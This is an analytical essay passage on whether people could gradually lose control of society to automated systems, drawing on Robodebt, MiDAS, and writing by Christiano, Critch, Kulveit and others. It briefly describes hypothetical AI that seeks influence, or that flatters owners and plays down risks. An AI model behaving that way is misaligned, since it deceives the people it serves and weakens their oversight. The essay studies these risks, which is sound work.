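Defenders of automation can reply, with plenty of evidence, that human officials also make mistakes and discriminate. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that virtually no AI was involved and that investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. The New York bail study found that a program could predict missed court dates better than judges. Dutch officials and judges imposed ruinous repayments for years, and people chose to include nationality in the risk model.

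An automated rule's errors can also be easier to correct than those of individual officials. The Australian government could identify the debts based on income averaging and cancel them together. If thousands of officials had each misjudged incomes in their own way, someone would have had to reopen every file. Bias can be easier to detect too, because an auditor can see that a model uses nationality, while an official who distrusts foreigners may never write that down.

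The harm an automated process can do depends on how many people it reaches as well as its error rate. Before Robodebt, Australian officials reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, which would have been 60,000 over three years. The first Robodebt plan covered more than 14 times that number in the same length of time. Even if the program had been as accurate as the officials, it could have harmed 14 times as many people. Its mistakes also repeatedly affected people with irregular incomes, who were often the least able to pay.

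The reply is more convincing if the automated process replaces worse human decisions and somebody checks the results. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same error faster. He thinks checking the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine gave it. This seems right for benefit decisions, which a department can reverse, but a missile strike has to be checked before it happens.

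Michigan offers one of the few direct comparisons between automated decisions and decisions involving staff. The agency's review found that 93% of the fraud findings MiDAS made automatically were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which staff took some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and staff often started from a suspicion that MiDAS had raised, so the figures do not show how accurate staff would have been without it.

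## Whether people could lose control to a system that no one directs

Robodebt ended after a court case, and Knight Capital's runaway trading lasted 45 minutes. People stopped both processes because they still had the power to do so. Some writers on AI fear that people could lose this power gradually, across the whole economy, without any person or machine trying to take it from them. Their argument has four premises:

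1. Organisations that automate outcompete those that do not, so machines make more and more decisions.
2. Organisations judge each automated step by a measurable target, which only roughly matches what people want.
3. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, money and consent.
4. By the time people notice that outcomes are getting worse for them, they have too little power left to change course.

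The conclusion is that as institutions need people less, outcomes may drift from what people want, and nobody will be able to correct them. Control here means the ability to change what the system does. People can give up work without losing control, as they do when they use a dishwasher.

Suppose a car insurer replaces its claims handlers with a workflow and lowers its prices. Its rivals do the same to keep their customers, and all of them judge their workflows by the cost per claim and the number of complaints. Handlers could object to refusals they thought unfair, and an insurer that needed hundreds of handlers had to take some notice. Replacing them removes one protection against unfair treatment, even though no manager decided to treat customers worse.

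### Four versions of the argument

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a car battery company. The batteries' inventor wants to improve the world, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses a car with one of the batteries to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, each time for good business reasons. Later an automated fund buys the company's shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but hardly any of it serves people.

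In Alexander's simplest example, one company buys steel and sells mining robots, while another buys mining robots and sells steel. The two could keep trading and growing without any human customers. Alexander doubted that a whole economy would end up like this, because people founded the first companies to sell things to people, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. But he thought such a loop might form by accident if each company in a long supply chain served the next one slightly badly. If each of 100 companies met 99% of its customer's wishes, the last might meet only 37% of what people originally wanted, though some of the errors would probably cancel out.

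Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) focuses more on targets than on ownership. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to win someone's vote, because it can count votes, but it can't learn how to help that person vote wisely this way. Likewise, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. Christiano expects machine learning to make this problem worse, because it can try far more strategies than people can and will find the ones that improve the number without improving anything else.

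People would notice some of these failures and choose better targets. But Christiano thinks correcting the targets would eventually become too complicated for people, who would give the job to automated systems with measurable targets of their own. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer for a while. Robodebt's managers, who counted completed reviews and money saved, had the same problem on a small scale. The second part of Christiano's essay covers a different danger, AI systems that actively seek influence.

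*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes processes that continue no matter which people or machines carry out the steps. One of his examples is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It hardly matters who walks in front.

Critch's main story is about a "production web" of companies. Software takes over management, then engineering, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too fast for regulators to follow. They also sell people very cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. Eventually their production uses up farmland and drinking water that people need.

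In one variation of Critch's story, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Both variations end the same way as the original. Critch concludes that making one company's AI safe would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete. This is a problem for Drexler's argument that separate services are safer, because the harm comes from how the companies interact.

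*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most detailed version. It distinguishes the influence people exert deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, from the influence they have because institutions can't function without them. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who may refuse an order. The paper cites states that live on oil revenue as evidence of what happens when this need weakens. These states can pay for the loyalty of the army and the elite without asking much of their citizens, who have less say as a result.

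Trying to solve this problem in one place may make it worse in another. If people lose their wages, a government could tax automated companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues also separate *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. Suppose people's income grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 30 years people are 81% richer, but their share of the economy has shrunk to about a tenth of what it was:

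$$\left(\frac{1.02}{1.10}\right)^{30} \approx 0.10.$$

This disempowerment is relative, and many people might not mind it. It becomes absolute if automated companies bid up the prices of land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

Some of these writers don't expect their own story to come true. Alexander thought superintelligent AI would probably appear in a laboratory before anyone could build such an economy. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that he expected people to make AI follow their intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe.

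### How capable the machines have to be

These stories are about gradual change, but most of them require very capable AI. Alexander's company has a superintelligent program in place of its chief executive, and Critch's software can settle conflicts among staff. Kulveit and colleagues explain that this capability matters because a calculator does arithmetic but a person has to know when the arithmetic applies, whereas AI can increasingly do both. The components of the insurance workflow can't tell when a method applies. A company built only from such components still needs people to handle the exceptions, and those people keep some influence over it.

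Some of the mechanisms need much less. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that accidentally raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. Simple multiplication is enough. If one program always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25% more than the first, each round multiplies the price by about 1.24. A $50 book would pass $20 million after 61 rounds. But buyers could ignore the book, so the loop had no power over anyone.

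Critch's story of a "flash war" is more worrying. Two countries watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to destroy the other if attacked. A detection system malfunctions and starts a war. The result is the same whether the system launches the weapons itself or reports an attack to officials who have orders to retaliate. A crude detector would be enough to start the war, because the countries have already decided to act on its output.

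The blogger titotal is sceptical of most stories about AI destroying humanity, but wrote one, *Slopworld 2035*, in which the machines are mediocre. In it, a corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm and dismisses 99% of the architects. Customers describe the building they want to a chatbot, which only fills in a list of specifications. A conventional program then assembles ready-made rooms to fit the list. When customers get frustrated, badly paid workers in India secretly take over from the chatbot. One block of flats ends up with its basement in the wrong place and no boiler room, but the developer still makes more profit than he would have with real architects. The tenants put up with mould because there is a housing shortage.

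Vastum's workflow is much like the insurer's, with a form reader, a fixed procedure and people out of sight. In the story, other professions follow, and society loses the experts who could have noticed the errors. Finally, an AI warning system mistakes balloons for nuclear missiles.

titotal thinks this very unlikely. The public already distrusts technology companies, so a backlash would probably come first, and the story has to give a few rich people control of politics and the media to prevent one. It also assumes that AI progress largely disappoints, and general models have improved far more than that. But people can overrate a good system as well as a bad one. The most believable part of the story is the block of flats, because the person who chose the workflow did not have to live with the result. Robodebt had the same flaw, without any AI or hype.

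### Customers and owners

A company that serves people badly should lose customers. A reader of *Ascended Economy?* similarly objected that machines can replace managers and investors but not the billions of people who consume what companies make. The objection is strong where customers can judge what they get and buy it elsewhere, as with a sandwich. It is weaker for insurance, because a customer may not know that a claim was refused unfairly, and weaker still for a benefits office, which has no competitors. Customers also need money, so if most people lost their wages and received nothing in their place, companies would have little reason to provide what they wanted.

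Organisations that keep people don't always lose to competitors that automate. The Bell companies kept their human operators for decades after rivals had automated, and still dominated the industry. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on his concept, recommends looking at market structure, such as whether there are monopolies or unions, instead of at particular firms. An insurer with many rivals would probably have to automate much sooner than Bell did.

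The strongest criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that the income would then go to those owners. Competition gives an owner a reason to stop supervising an AI system, but no reason to let it keep the profits. Even if AI systems did earn wages, companies could copy them until those wages barely covered their running costs, and governments could tax the rest. On this view, a small number of owners and officials would become extremely powerful, but humanity as a whole would not lose control. The essay guesses that if people can make AI do what they intend, an extreme concentration of power is about ten times more likely than everyone losing control.

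Defenders of the argument can reply that people can own something without directing it. Christiano imagines investors who try to use their profits to change the world but only receive advice that makes them feel they have succeeded. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landowners, who held a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. An owner with a truthful and capable AI adviser would be harder to fool, but this safeguard depends on people wanting such advisers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world in which most customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, while people who insist on the truth adopt less AI and lose influence. Its author found this version of the argument more convincing than expected.

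The criticism seems right about who is likely to gain, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. A claims handler who loses her job and owns no shares has lost her influence, whether it went to shareholders or to machines.

It also makes Critch's ending harder to believe. Shareholders would not want a company that obeyed them to use up the water they drink. Each company might still do some of the damage, because its shareholders would get all of its profit and suffer only a small part of the harm. Pollution works this way today, and governments limit it with laws.

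### Voters and regulators

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that the gradual scenarios leave out this kind of resistance. In those scenarios, feedback only makes things worse, and society moves towards disaster with little opposition. He thinks people's expectations will change events long before the machines do. A bank with sound finances will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect to lose their jobs or their vote may organise against AI early.

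People have fought automation, but their victories can be limited. American dockworkers won a rule on repacking containers, but employers could pay into a fund instead of bringing the old work back to the pier. Jedlička makes it much less plausible that the drift would continue unopposed. He doesn't show that the opposition would win, and he expects that conflict over AI could itself be extremely disruptive.

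Critch would reply that a country that restrains its companies falls behind. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about their own proposals, such as requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue. The more profit a rule prevents, the harder companies will try to get around it, and countries that adopt such rules may end up weaker than those that don't. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful about cooperation, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and their leaders would not want to lose power themselves. However, this gives the leaders a stronger reason to protect their own power than to protect everyone else's.

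### Slow adoption and reversal

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products. In his slides on this argument, Narayanan stresses that a model's test scores don't show whether a product built on it is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that AI does good or harm only when someone deploys it, which gives people many opportunities to intervene. They think this would remain true even if AI began improving itself.

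The evidence on speed is mixed. The software company that set out to double its developers' output did so fairly quickly, in about a year. But across GitHub, finished releases rose far less than the amount of code, a delay that Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

Slow adoption does not by itself count against an argument about gradual change. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology can have gradual effects and still be unlike earlier ones. A slow change can also be permanent, as it was for telephone customers who missed their operators. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they chose not to describe a more distant future because they reject scenarios in which AI advances very suddenly. Their case is therefore better evidence about the next few years than about an economy that has needed few workers for a generation.

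The important question is whether people can reverse a change after they see its effects. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can deal with problems as they appear, when they will understand them much better. This is persuasive for a single bad system, but less so once many organisations rely on automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills that they think machines will soon replace. An insurer that dismissed its claims handlers ten years ago can switch off its workflow, but it may find nobody who can do the work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how an institution could get into this position by treating human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees, almost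 everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back and could prevent it.

Capable AI might also help people recover control. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a world of slightly misguided AI would not last. As long as AI mostly did what people wanted, they would use it to build better AI and to undo harms such as manipulative social media. If they could no longer do that, they would soon lose control almost completely. This objection doesn't apply to unintelligent components, because they can't help people notice a mistake, such as a payment rule with the wrong target. They are, however, much less able than capable AI to push people out of the economy.

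### What would count as evidence

Nobody has yet defined gradual disempowerment precisely enough to measure it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says this is true even for military systems, and suggests tracking human control over time because people might give up their authority before anyone noticed. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount of money it spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws.

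Counting the people who remain in a workflow would not be enough to show whether people still control it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, warns that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the values of the people in those teams no longer shaped the results. The dermatologists who gave up right answers for wrong ones show how someone can approve a decision without really making it.

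Each premise suggests observations that would make it more or less believable:

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition forces organisations to automate | Firms that keep people in charge lose business even though their service is as good | Such firms survive for decades in competitive markets |
| Measurable targets lead away from what people want | Complaints fall while random audits find more unfair refusals | Complaints and audits improve together |
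| Institutions serve people because they need them | Governments that live on taxes from automated firms become less responsive to voters | Those governments respond to voters as well as others do |
| People will be unable to change course | Voters or owners order a change, but organisations can't carry it out or competition soon reverses it | People withdraw profitable systems and keep them withdrawn |

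Robodebt is evidence against the last premise, because Australia stopped the scheme and repaid much of the money. But it is weak evidence, since the government still needed its citizens' votes and taxes, and it could stop averaging incomes without replacing a profession.

The two sides disagree about whether the owners of automated companies would still be in charge. Both expect workers' share of income to fall, so seeing it fall would not settle the dispute. A better test would be for the shareholders of an automated insurer to vote for something unprofitable, such as paying every customer whose claim resembles the phone claim. If the workflow then paid those customers and the insurer stayed in business, the shareholders would still have control. If they reversed the decision within a year because cheaper rivals were taking the insurer's customers, the argument from competition would look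 much stronger, even though every machine had followed its instructions.
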